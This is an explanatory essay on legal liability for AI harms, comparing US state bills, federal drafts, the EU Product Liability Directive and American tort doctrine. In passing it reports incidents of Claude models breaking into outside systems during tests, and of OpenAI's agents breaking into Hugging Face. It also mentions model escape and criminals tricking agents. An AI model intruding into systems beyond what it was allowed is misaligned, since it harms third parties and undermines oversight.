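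Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk environment fits some harms better than others. When software ranks job applicants, most of the danger comes from the setting. But someone could ask an ordinary chatbot at home for help making a nerve agent, one of the harms SB 1047 targeted, and no list of high-risk environments would include homes. Newsom was right about the burden, however. A developer would have needed the protocol, the yearly audit and the signed statement of compliance even if every customer used its model to summarise meetings. But no developer can promise that all its customers will use a model so harmlessly, so the law has to either make developers prepare for their worst users or accept that some developers will not.

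He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, which is an argument only against the size trigger. He agreed with the bill's author on the need to act before a catastrophe.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a shorter law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. It forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing, with no meaningful human intervention, what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm caused by a hacker who used a model's instructions to attack the power grid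 himself would have counted under SB 1047's definition but not under New York's.

The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones without showing that anyone had been hurt. The Act did not provide for damages and expressly gave private parties no right to sue under it. It was therefore much closer to a pure release ban than SB 1047, which reserved its penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

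Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on changes. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

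The amending bill, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in January, repealed the ban along with the rest of the article. The replacement contains no ban on releasing a model because it is dangerous. Its only bar on deployment applies to large developers that have not filed a disclosure statement with the state and paid their share of the regulator's costs. Developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

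The new text still describes a disaster, now called a "catastrophic risk", in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the definition now mainly determines what companies have to write about. If a model gives expert help to someone who releases a pathogen, and sixty people die, the developer must report this within 72 hours. If it does so, and has published honest documents and followed them, it has not breached the Act.

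A small part of the old rule may survive through the frameworks that large developers must publish for managing catastrophic risk. Each framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a framework says the company will not release a model above a certain level of danger, releasing one anyway is unlawful. But the company writes that commitment itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The regulator can make rules to implement the Act, but the additional requirements mentioned in the text concern reporting and publication, so the regulator would struggle to reinstate the ban that way.

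Hochul's complaint had some basis. Nobody can say exactly how large a chance of a hundred deaths is unreasonable, so a company can't be sure what would expose it to a $30 million penalty. Courts have long applied similar words in negligence cases, but mostly to familiar activities such as driving, where juries already have a sense of what careful people do.

### Laws that require plans and reports

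The amendments brought New York into line with California, which had replaced SB 1047 with a disclosure law. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to give a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law has been in force since January 2026 and requires incident reports within 15 days (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026).

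Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in 2026. The Illinois Senate Democrats quoted an adviser to an advocacy group who praised the bill because it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

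None of these laws prohibits causing a catastrophe or releasing a model likely to cause one. Coglianese and Crum call laws of this kind leashes. A developer that honestly reports a serious risk and releases the model anyway does not break the rule against false statements, because that rule covers only what the developer tells people. Disclosure can still matter if a victim later sues under ordinary law. If the developer's published assessment mentions pathogens, for example, it is hard for the developer to argue that an attack with one was unforeseeable.

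### Federal drafts

Debate in Congress returned to prohibiting harmful results in late 2026. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models and freedom for states to go further. A later discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

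Such liability might cover incidents like the four described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. The companies whose systems they entered are injured strangers in the sense used here, and their losses would be far too small to count as critical harm in California or New York. The Texas statute would not help them either, because it requires intent. The SAFE AI Act draft does apply to unintended harms.

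When other people use a model, the developer's liability depends largely on whose intention counts. If a criminal tells a model to empty a stranger's bank account, the criminal intended the theft and the developer did not. A rule about actions the developer did not intend would make it liable for almost every crime committed with its model. If "unintended" means that nobody asked for the action, the developer would be liable only for what the model does without being told to. The second reading is narrower and fits the reported wording better, since that wording refers to actions that models take. But it would leave unknown malicious users to other laws.

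In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for people to sue AI companies whose customers they are not, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block the release of a model that risked more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. A threshold for intervention can also limit intervention if the government has to prove that a model crosses it.

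### A bill to shield developers

The Illinois General Assembly considered the reverse of an outcome-based prohibition in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. A developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol, following it before release, and publishing a transparency report at release. Alternatively, it could agree to be bound by the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models or give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Cutinello, a reporter at The Daily Line, described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI.

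The shield would have removed liability for negligence. Suppose a developer could have blocked a dangerous kind of request for a few thousand dollars but never thought of it, and 150 people died as a result. The developer is negligent under Learned Hand's formula but not reckless, because it never noticed the risk. If it had met the paperwork requirements, the families would get nothing from it. A developer that released the model after its staff found the problem could lose the protection, so careful testing would have slightly increased a developer's legal risk.

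The threshold also had the odd effect that a careless developer could have been liable if its model contributed to 99 deaths but immune if it contributed to 100. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in ways much like those in New York's original text. Victims of smaller disasters would have kept their ordinary claims.

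Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's bill, SB 3444, was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and hold developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, as normally happens when a bill misses a deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*).

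### Proving that the model made a difference

Suppose that a man with some training in chemistry uses a chatbot to help him make a toxic gas and kills 150 people. He is a murderer whatever the chatbot contributed. Holding the developer responsible as well requires a link between the model and the deaths, and the texts describe the link differently:

| Text | Required link between model and harm | Information available elsewhere |
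|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The model caused or materially enabled the harm | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | The developer's use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled it, with further conditions if a human inflicted it | No exclusion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer's activities will materially contribute to it | Excluded if publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model |

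SB 1047 separates enabling from causing, so enabling presumably requires less. It would be hard to show that the chatbot caused the attack when the man chose to carry it out, but much easier to argue that the chatbot enabled it. The bill therefore largely avoided the problem that defeated the prosecution in Kennedy's case.

New York's original text counted harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" against the developer only if three conditions were met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and that person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. The third condition was a test of safeguards, which asked whether better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

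None of this requires the developer to have heard of the man. The word "probable" is hard to apply. Any particular user is extremely unlikely to poison someone, but among hundreds of millions of users, it may be likely that somebody will try. The developer would almost always win if a court considered only the particular user, but a developer with a popular model would often lose if the court considered all users together. The text does not specify which approach courts should take. They would probably ask about the general type of misuse, as in the Mississippi case of the burning rat, but "probable consequence" is stricter than foreseeability alone.

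The information exclusions matter because language models are trained almost entirely on existing text. A developer will argue that a user could have found the same chemistry in a library. Under New York's amended wording, the exclusion would apply only if the library offered the information in a substantially similar form. Facts scattered across twenty journal articles are arguably not similar in form to a single ordered plan with the mistakes corrected. Under SB 1047's looser test, the information only had to be reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Even then, an ordinary person might not be able to get it from the twenty articles.

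The two laws also differ on whether other AI models count as a public source. New York's law excludes all foundation models, its term for general-purpose models. SB 1047 excluded only covered models and their derivatives, so a developer could have argued in its defence that a model below the size threshold gave the same answer. As small models improve, that defence would have covered more of what large models can do.

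Even with a clear definition, the model's contribution is a matter of probability. Let *p*₀ be the chance that an attempted attack succeeds without the model and *p*₁ the chance that it succeeds with it. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the probability that it made the difference in a given successful attack is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose the model raises an attack's chance of success from 2% to 3%. If an attack succeeds, there is a one in three chance that it would have failed without the model. Civil courts normally ask whether something is more likely than not, so a victim who has to show that the attack would have failed without the model loses. She could win on these figures alone only if the model more than doubled the chance of success. Yet if 200 people try, we would expect six successful attacks instead of four. At 150 deaths each, that is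 300 more deaths, and the victims of all six attacks would fail to prove that the model was responsible for theirs.

A release ban handles this better because it addresses the total risk, so nobody has to identify which two attacks the model added. But the ban requires the regulator to estimate both probabilities before release, when there may have been no attacks to learn from. Liability for "materially enabling" a harm is a middle option. It can cover a model that helped with an attack that might have succeeded anyway, if a court accepts that raising the odds by half is material.

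The claimant also needs evidence of what the model did. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that critical harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to their models. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs of the man's questions. If he downloaded an open-weight model, the only record may be on his own computer, and he has a motive to destroy it.

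## European product liability and the general-purpose model as a component

A 1985 European law makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it, extends this liability to software, including AI systems, and makes claims easier to prove. The new rules cover products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December, which would have left products released on that day outside both laws. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May. A chatbot released earlier may come under the new rules if it is substantially updated, because it then counts as a new product.

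### Harm, products and services

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Unlike the Californian and New York texts, it sets no minimum scale of harm, so one child with a burnt hand can sue. Only human beings can claim, and they cannot claim for data they use for work or for property they use only for work. The Directive does not cover economic loss, discrimination or invasions of privacy on their own, so the woman who lost her job over the debt collector's phone call would have no claim.

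Software counts as a product whether people download it or use it over the internet. Services and information do not count, and a chatbot resembles both. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes that courts ask who is using the software. Someone who drives her own car uses a product, while a taxi passenger buys a service. Under this test, a consumer chatbot is a product because the user chooses it, decides when to use it, types the prompts and is the first to check the answers. A hospital that runs patients' scans through an AI system provides them with a service, but the developer has still supplied the hospital with a product. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this question.

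A precedent on information is the 2021 Krone case, in which the Court refused to apply product liability to a newspaper that had printed harmful advice. The European Law Institute distinguishes text that software merely displays from text that it generates. If a social network shows somebody's post recommending a horseradish poultice for eight hours instead of eight minutes, the post is information. If the network's AI system composes the same bad recipe from several sources, the network is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. Most of what a language model writes would count as generated text.

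### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or the law requires. The court starts from what the public at large may expect, rather than what the particular victim hoped for. It then considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its ability to learn after release, the other products people are likely to use with it, and the needs of the group it is meant for.

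One of these circumstances is "reasonably foreseeable use", which extends well beyond the intended purpose. According to the recitals, it includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a worker losing concentration at a machine or the ordinary behaviour of children. Another recital, explaining a rule of proof, refers to uses that result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

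Finally, the court decides whether the product was safe enough in that use. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer cannot avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong. The model's unpredictability is no defence either, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that follows. However, the European Law Institute stresses that the public is not entitled to expect absolute safety, and that causing damage does not by itself make a product defective. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's correct instructions for cleaning gutters and falls off the ladder has suffered harm but has no claim.

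The test therefore needs no list of uses, and a court can find a model defective in an application that no legislator considered, as long as that application was reasonably foreseeable. This makes the Directive an outcome-based rule that also requires a defect. Liability is strict, but how far it differs from negligence in practice depends on whether judges may weigh the cost of making a product safer against the benefit, which the Court has not settled. If they may, many design disputes will look much like applications of Learned Hand's negligence formula.

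Deliberate crime is the hardest case. Somebody will predictably ask a chatbot how to make a toxic gas, but that use is unlawful, so it is probably not "reasonably foreseeable" in the sense above. Yet Article 13 bars courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals mention a person who exploits a security vulnerability. The best way to reconcile the two is to ask what the criminal exploited. If he tricks an AI agent into deleting a stranger's family photographs, he has exploited a weakness in the product, and the stranger has a good claim against its maker. If he asks for the toxic gas recipe and uses it, his victims would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect models not to answer such questions. That argument is reasonable, since the list of circumstances is open-ended, but it is untested.

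### Who has to pay

The manufacturer of the final product is liable for defects in all of it, including components that it built in or allowed somebody else to build in. A company that only puts its own name on a product also counts as its manufacturer. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable too, if the component made the product defective. The law firm Freshfields notes that the victim can sue either manufacturer directly. Each owes the victim full compensation, which no contract can limit, and they settle their shares between themselves under national law.

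If a manufacturer is based outside the Union, as most leading model developers are, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is also liable. Distributors are normally not liable if they can name one of these companies, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that courts should take the threshold from the AI Act, so that whoever becomes the provider of a modified model also becomes its manufacturer. The European AI Office has suggested setting that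 threshold at one third of the original training compute. Hacker and Holweg would add a check for changes in risk, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute.

This matters less to the software firm with the voice agent, which is already the agent's manufacturer, than to people who fine-tune a model and pass on the model itself. They can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect, but this will often be difficult because fine-tuning spreads its changes through the parameters.

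### Is a bare model a component?

A bare model is a set of trained parameters without an app around it. The Directive refers to AI systems but never to AI models, although Hacker and Holweg read it as covering both. A model used in a product is covered in either case because it counts as a component, which the Directive defines as "any item, whether tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product or inter-connects with it. Trained parameters inside an app are an intangible item. If the app instead sends each question to the developer's servers, the model is inter-connected with the app. It may also be a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, and related services are components too.

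A model becomes a component once a company builds it into a product, and its developer can then be liable as the component's manufacturer. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* likewise concludes that if a driving system makes a car hit someone, the model developer can be liable alongside the carmaker. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) shows that the boundary between a model and a system causes a lot of trouble under the AI Act, but it hardly matters for product liability, because a component need not be a system.

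A developer would have a weak argument that a model running inside an app is not a product. It might object that information and "the mere source code of software" are not products, and that a file of parameters is only a list of numbers, but the harm comes from what the software does when a computer executes it. The argument is stronger when a user downloads a bare model and connects it to something himself. The app's manufacturer did not control that integration, and the victim can sue the model developer only if the model is a product in its own right. It probably is, as software, but the text leaves room for dispute.

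The victim must still show that the model itself was defective. It is unclear what safety the public may expect from something that companies buy to build other products. The foreseeable uses of a general-purpose model range from poetry to medical triage, and people do not expect the same caution in both. American courts have separate rules for component suppliers, while European law applies the same defect test to them as to other manufacturers and then gives them a special defence.

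### Open-weight models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes such a model and a company builds it into an app, the company, not the university, is liable for defects in the model.

A company's liability for a model it publishes depends mostly on whether the release is commercial. Charging a price is commercial, and so is taking personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Giving a product away can also be commercial, and the recitals give the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. A company that releases a model free to attract customers to its cloud service is arguably doing something similar. But it could argue that, under another recital, putting open-source software in an open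 repository does not normally count as making it available on the market, and a court could decide either way.

Many open-weight models would also fall outside the Directive's description of open-source software, which requires a licence allowing anyone to run, change and share it. BLOOM's licence does not meet this requirement because it bans using the model to give medical advice. This would matter little to a non-commercial publisher, which does not legally place the model on the market and has a separate defence on that ground. A company that publishes such a model commercially has neither the open-source exemption nor that defence.

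### Defences when the use was unknown

A company cannot defend itself simply by showing that it had never heard of a use. Three of the defences in Article 11 come close to allowing this, but the company has to prove the facts for each.

A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect is attributable to the final product's design or to instructions it received from the final product's manufacturer. This is the most useful defence for a model developer. If a customer switches off the safety filters or tells the model never to refuse a question, the developer can argue that the danger comes from the customer's design. But the defence fails if the model gives the same dangerous answer in every product that uses it, even if the developer had never heard of the customer.

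A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. Everyone in the industry knows that language models sometimes give dangerous advice, so a developer would have to argue that no test could have found the particular failure. The outcome depends on how generally the court describes the defect, as it did for the rat in Mississippi. Member states may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

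The remaining defence is that the defect probably arose after release. A manufacturer cannot use it where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update, a related service or a substantial modification within its control. It remains in control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a model on the developer's own servers means as long as anybody can use it. The court can also judge what safety people were entitled to expect when the product left the manufacturer's control, rather than at release. If users discover in 2028 that a simple phrase makes a 2026 model encourage self-harm, the developer cannot rely on what people knew in 2026.

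The developer of a downloaded model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Under the recitals, liability for missing security updates should not apply where installation is beyond the manufacturer's control. A developer that releases its model for download therefore faces less liability than one that keeps it on its own servers and monitors for abuse, even though the law is meant to promote safety.

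### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. She usually has only a few screenshots, while the companies hold the test results and logs. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within what is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form. A defendant cannot refuse because the evidence contains trade secrets, but the court can restrict who sees them.

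The court then presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court also presumes the causal link. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

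None of them removes the difficulty that a person often makes the final decision. The European Law Institute points out that when a chatbot's answer leads someone to harm himself, national law decides whether his own act breaks the causal link. Courts in different countries could therefore treat identical conversations differently, much as English law and some American law differ on whether a heroin supplier is responsible for the death of a user who injects himself.

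### A worked example: the tutoring app

Suppose in 2027 a firm in Budapest releases a homework app for children aged nine to twelve. The app sends their questions to a general-purpose model on an American developer's servers, along with a standing instruction to answer every question fully and never refuse. An eleven-year-old asks for a volcano experiment, and the app tells her to shake vinegar and baking soda in a sealed glass jar. She does, and the jar bursts and injures her eye. Her treatment costs €30,000, and a court values her pain and suffering at €60,000.

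1. The app is a product. The girl chose to use it, she typed the question, and nobody else checked the answer. The software generated the instructions, so it does not benefit from the exception for mere information.
2. The eye injury is damage that the Directive covers, and national law provides for the €60,000. If the app had only taught her bad chemistry and she had failed an exam, she would have no claim.
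3. The app is very probably defective. Its users are children, so the public may expect more caution from it, and children foreseeably try out what a tutor describes. A line in the terms telling them to ask an adult does not change this.
4. Her parents have a screenshot. They ask the court to order the firm to produce its logs, its safety tests and the standing instruction. If it refuses, the court presumes the defect.
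5. She filled the jar herself, so Hungarian law decides whether her act breaks the causal link, but a burst jar is a typical result of such advice. In principle her own carelessness could reduce the award. Her parents' failure to supervise her could not, because the Directive treats them as third parties.
6. The firm owes her €90,000, even if the fault lay entirely in the model.
7. The family also sues the American developer. The model is a component, but they must prove that it was defective and made the app defective.

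For this last step, Hacker and Holweg propose comparing the original model with the customised product. An expert could ask each the same question 1,000 times and count the dangerous answers. Three possible results show how the liability would move:

| Dangerous answers, bare model | Dangerous answers, app | Probable cause | Whom the family can make pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | The firm's standing instruction | The firm |
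| 58 | 60 | The model | The firm or the developer |
| 20 | 60 | Both | The firm or the developer |

In the last case, the family can collect all €90,000 from the firm. If the national court then divides the loss according to these counts, the firm can recover €30,000, a third of the loss, from the developer.

Hacker and Holweg would clear the developer of liability if the bare model does not produce the harmful output "with statistical significance". That threshold doesn't really work, because with enough trials an expert can establish almost any failure rate with confidence. A rate of two dangerous answers in 1,000 would mean 2,000 dangerous answers if a million children each received one answer. The court has to decide which rate the public must accept from a model, because statistics cannot settle that question.

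The developer gains little by saying that it had never heard of the firm, because homework is among the most predictable uses of a language model. If its terms also banned products for children, the ban cannot limit the family's rights, though it may affect what the court thinks people could expect of the model. The use was still foreseeable if the developer knew that customers were ignoring the ban.

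If a university had published the model free of charge for research, the firm would be the only possible defendant, even if the bare model had given 58 dangerous answers. If the firm then went bankrupt, the girl would get nothing under the Directive unless Hungary had a compensation scheme for such cases.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a companion law in September 2022 for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended extending it to general-purpose systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. It said this was because it foresaw no agreement,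 according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The announcement came after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation in a speech in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) judged that the proposal's prospects had already been poor.

The withdrawal mostly affects people the product rules do not cover. The woman who lost her job has to prove somebody's fault under national law, without a European presumption to help her. So do victims of discrimination or defamation, and anyone whose complaint is about how a deployer used a sound product. Companies are in the same position, because only human beings can claim under the product rules. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, therefore could not use those rules after OpenAI's agents broke into it in the summer of 2026.

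National law offers victims some protection. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it learned that its search suggestions were defaming someone. Hacker and Holweg think the same reasoning applies to language models. They also expect courts to use the AI Act's duties, such as informing downstream developers about a model, to decide how much care the law requires. But these rules differ between countries, and victims generally have to find their own evidence.

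Debate over AI liability rules has resumed. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new legislation in an October debate, and that one Green member wanted it to cover testing and development as well. The centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. That is a weak answer on liability, because the Act gives injured people no express right to damages.

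### National laws

Member states must write a directive into national law before a victim can rely on it against a company, and many are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. States generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient. However, drafts in Finland and Sweden used softer wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the wider presumption, and a court may have to decide whether that is allowed.

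Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must read existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. If that law cannot be read to cover software, a victim may be left with a slow claim against the state for failing to legislate in time.

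## Defective design and other people's misuse in American tort law

The United States has no national product liability statute like the European directive. Each state has its own rules, mostly made by judges, and lawyers look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability for what those rules have in common. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published this summary in 1998, and it becomes law only where a court adopts it. Under the Restatement, as under the directive, a seller is liable only when a defect in its product harms somebody, but American disputes are largely about what alternative design the seller could have used.

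### Defective designs and missing warnings

CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints the Restatement's definitions of three kinds of product defect, which are manufacturing defects, defective designs and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a batch. Someone harmed by a chatbot's answer might argue that the answer was a manufacturing defect because the developer meant the model to refuse. But every user gets the same trained parameters, so it is more natural to treat the flaw as part of the design.

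A design is defective if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a "reasonable alternative design", and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In most cases this amounts to Learned Hand's formula applied to a change in the product. Let *C* be the cost of the safer design, including any usefulness it sacrifices, *L* the average loss per accident, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ the expected number of accidents without and with the change. The seller should have made the change if:

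*C* < (*n*₀ − *n*₁) × *L*

Suppose 40 people a year injure themselves by following a chatbot's advice on mixing cleaning products, at an average loss of $500,000, and a filter would cut the number of injuries to 10. The filter would prevent $15 million in losses a year. If it costs $2 million a year to run and blocks harmless questions worth $1 million a year to users, the design without it is defective.

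The claimant has to prove that the alternative design was feasible, which usually means paying an expert. A rival's model that already had the filter would be good evidence. The developer's own later fix is harder to use, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally do not let a claimant use improvements made after the injury to prove a defect.

Some states do not require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. They use an older test that asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is close to the European rule. According to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024), about half the states have dropped or restricted this test in favour of weighing risk against utility. Florida's Supreme Court kept it in 2015, so a family suing there can argue that no parent expects a homework app to recommend an explosive experiment, without showing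 how the app could have been designed more safely.

A product is also defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. Companies like warnings because they are cheap, but under the Restatement's commentary, a warning is not a substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available. Warnings also don't help an injured stranger who never sees them, such as a person who answers a call from a voice agent.

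### Foreseeable misuse and other people's crimes

Sellers are responsible for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Crashing is not an intended use of a car, but since the late 1960s American courts have expected carmakers to design for crashes because some drivers will inevitably have them. Similarly, a furniture company should expect people to stand on its chairs to change light bulbs, but it need not expect someone to stack six chairs and climb them.

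Forbidding a use in its terms therefore protects a seller less than it might hope. If a developer's terms ban medical advice, the ban suggests that the developer foresaw requests for it. The user's carelessness can still reduce the award, by an amount that depends on the state. The Restatement leaves causation and the claimant's own fault to local law, according to an article titled *Restatement Third, Torts*.

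Courts often treat a third person's deliberate crime differently, as a superseding cause, meaning a new cause that relieves the original defendant of responsibility. The main exception is when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a company whose lock opens with a hairpin cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

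Fertiliser manufacturers faced this problem after bombers used fertiliser explosives to attack the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Victims or property owners sued the manufacturers in both cases. The claimants in the New York case argued that additives would have made the fertiliser much harder to detonate. Federal appeals courts rejected the Oklahoma City claim in 1998 and the New York claim in 1999. The judges in the New York case held that the manufacturers had no duty to guard against a criminal use entirely foreign to the product's purpose.

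These are the best precedents for a developer whose model helps someone make a toxic gas. People had made bombs from fertiliser before, and an alternative design existed, but the manufacturers still won. However, a bag of fertiliser cannot respond to its buyer's intentions, whereas a chatbot receives requests in words, and its developer can train it to refuse a request for help making a toxic gas while it continues to answer everyone else. The alternative design therefore burdens lawful users less than a weaker fertiliser would burden farmers. A court might also compare the chatbot with the lock, since developers now train models to refuse such requests and advertise that they do.

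### Makers of sound components

Many general-purpose products reach their users as components of other products. The Restatement's component-parts doctrine protects a company that supplies a sound part for another company's defective product. The supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration made the product defective and so caused the harm. The European directive reaches a similar result, partly through a special defence, but the component maker has to prove the facts supporting that defence.

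The doctrine's most famous test involved jaw implants made by Vitek, a small Houston company. Vitek made them partly from Teflon, which it bought from DuPont. Chewing broke up the implants, and in many patients the fragments caused a reaction that destroyed the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont.

DuPont had sold Teflon for many purposes and had warned Vitek's founder that it did not make the material for medical use. Several federal appeals courts ruled for DuPont. The judges reasoned that Teflon was safe in most of its uses, that Vitek had chosen to use it in a jaw implant and had designed the implant, and that a bulk supplier could not reasonably study every product its customers made. A ruling against DuPont would have meant that it needed surgeons to assess jaw implants and food scientists to assess frying pans.

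But DuPont spent years and tens of millions of dollars winning these cases, over implants that each contained a few cents' worth of Teflon. In the early 1990s, it and other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales to companies making permanent implants, because even lawsuits they won cost them far more than the business was worth.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after suppliers' liability risk surged around 1990. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that changed all medical patenting equally. Implant patenting fell by about 36% relative to the other devices, but there was no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves.

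The scandal may instead have discouraged inventors by frightening surgeons and patients away from implants, but that would explain a fall in jaw implant patents better than a fall in implant patents as a whole. Because the study measures patents, not effects on patients, it cannot show whether the missing inventions would have done more good than harm. It is still unusually good evidence that liability at the top of a supply chain can reduce innovation further down, even when the suppliers win in court.

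Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which lets a supplier of raw materials or components for implants have a patient's claim dismissed early and cheaply. The supplier loses this protection if it made or sold the implant, or if its materials did not meet the specifications in the contract. After the trial, a court can bring a dismissed supplier back into the case if the supplier's negligence contributed to the harm and the patient cannot collect the full award from anyone else. The law does not cover the silicone in breast implants.

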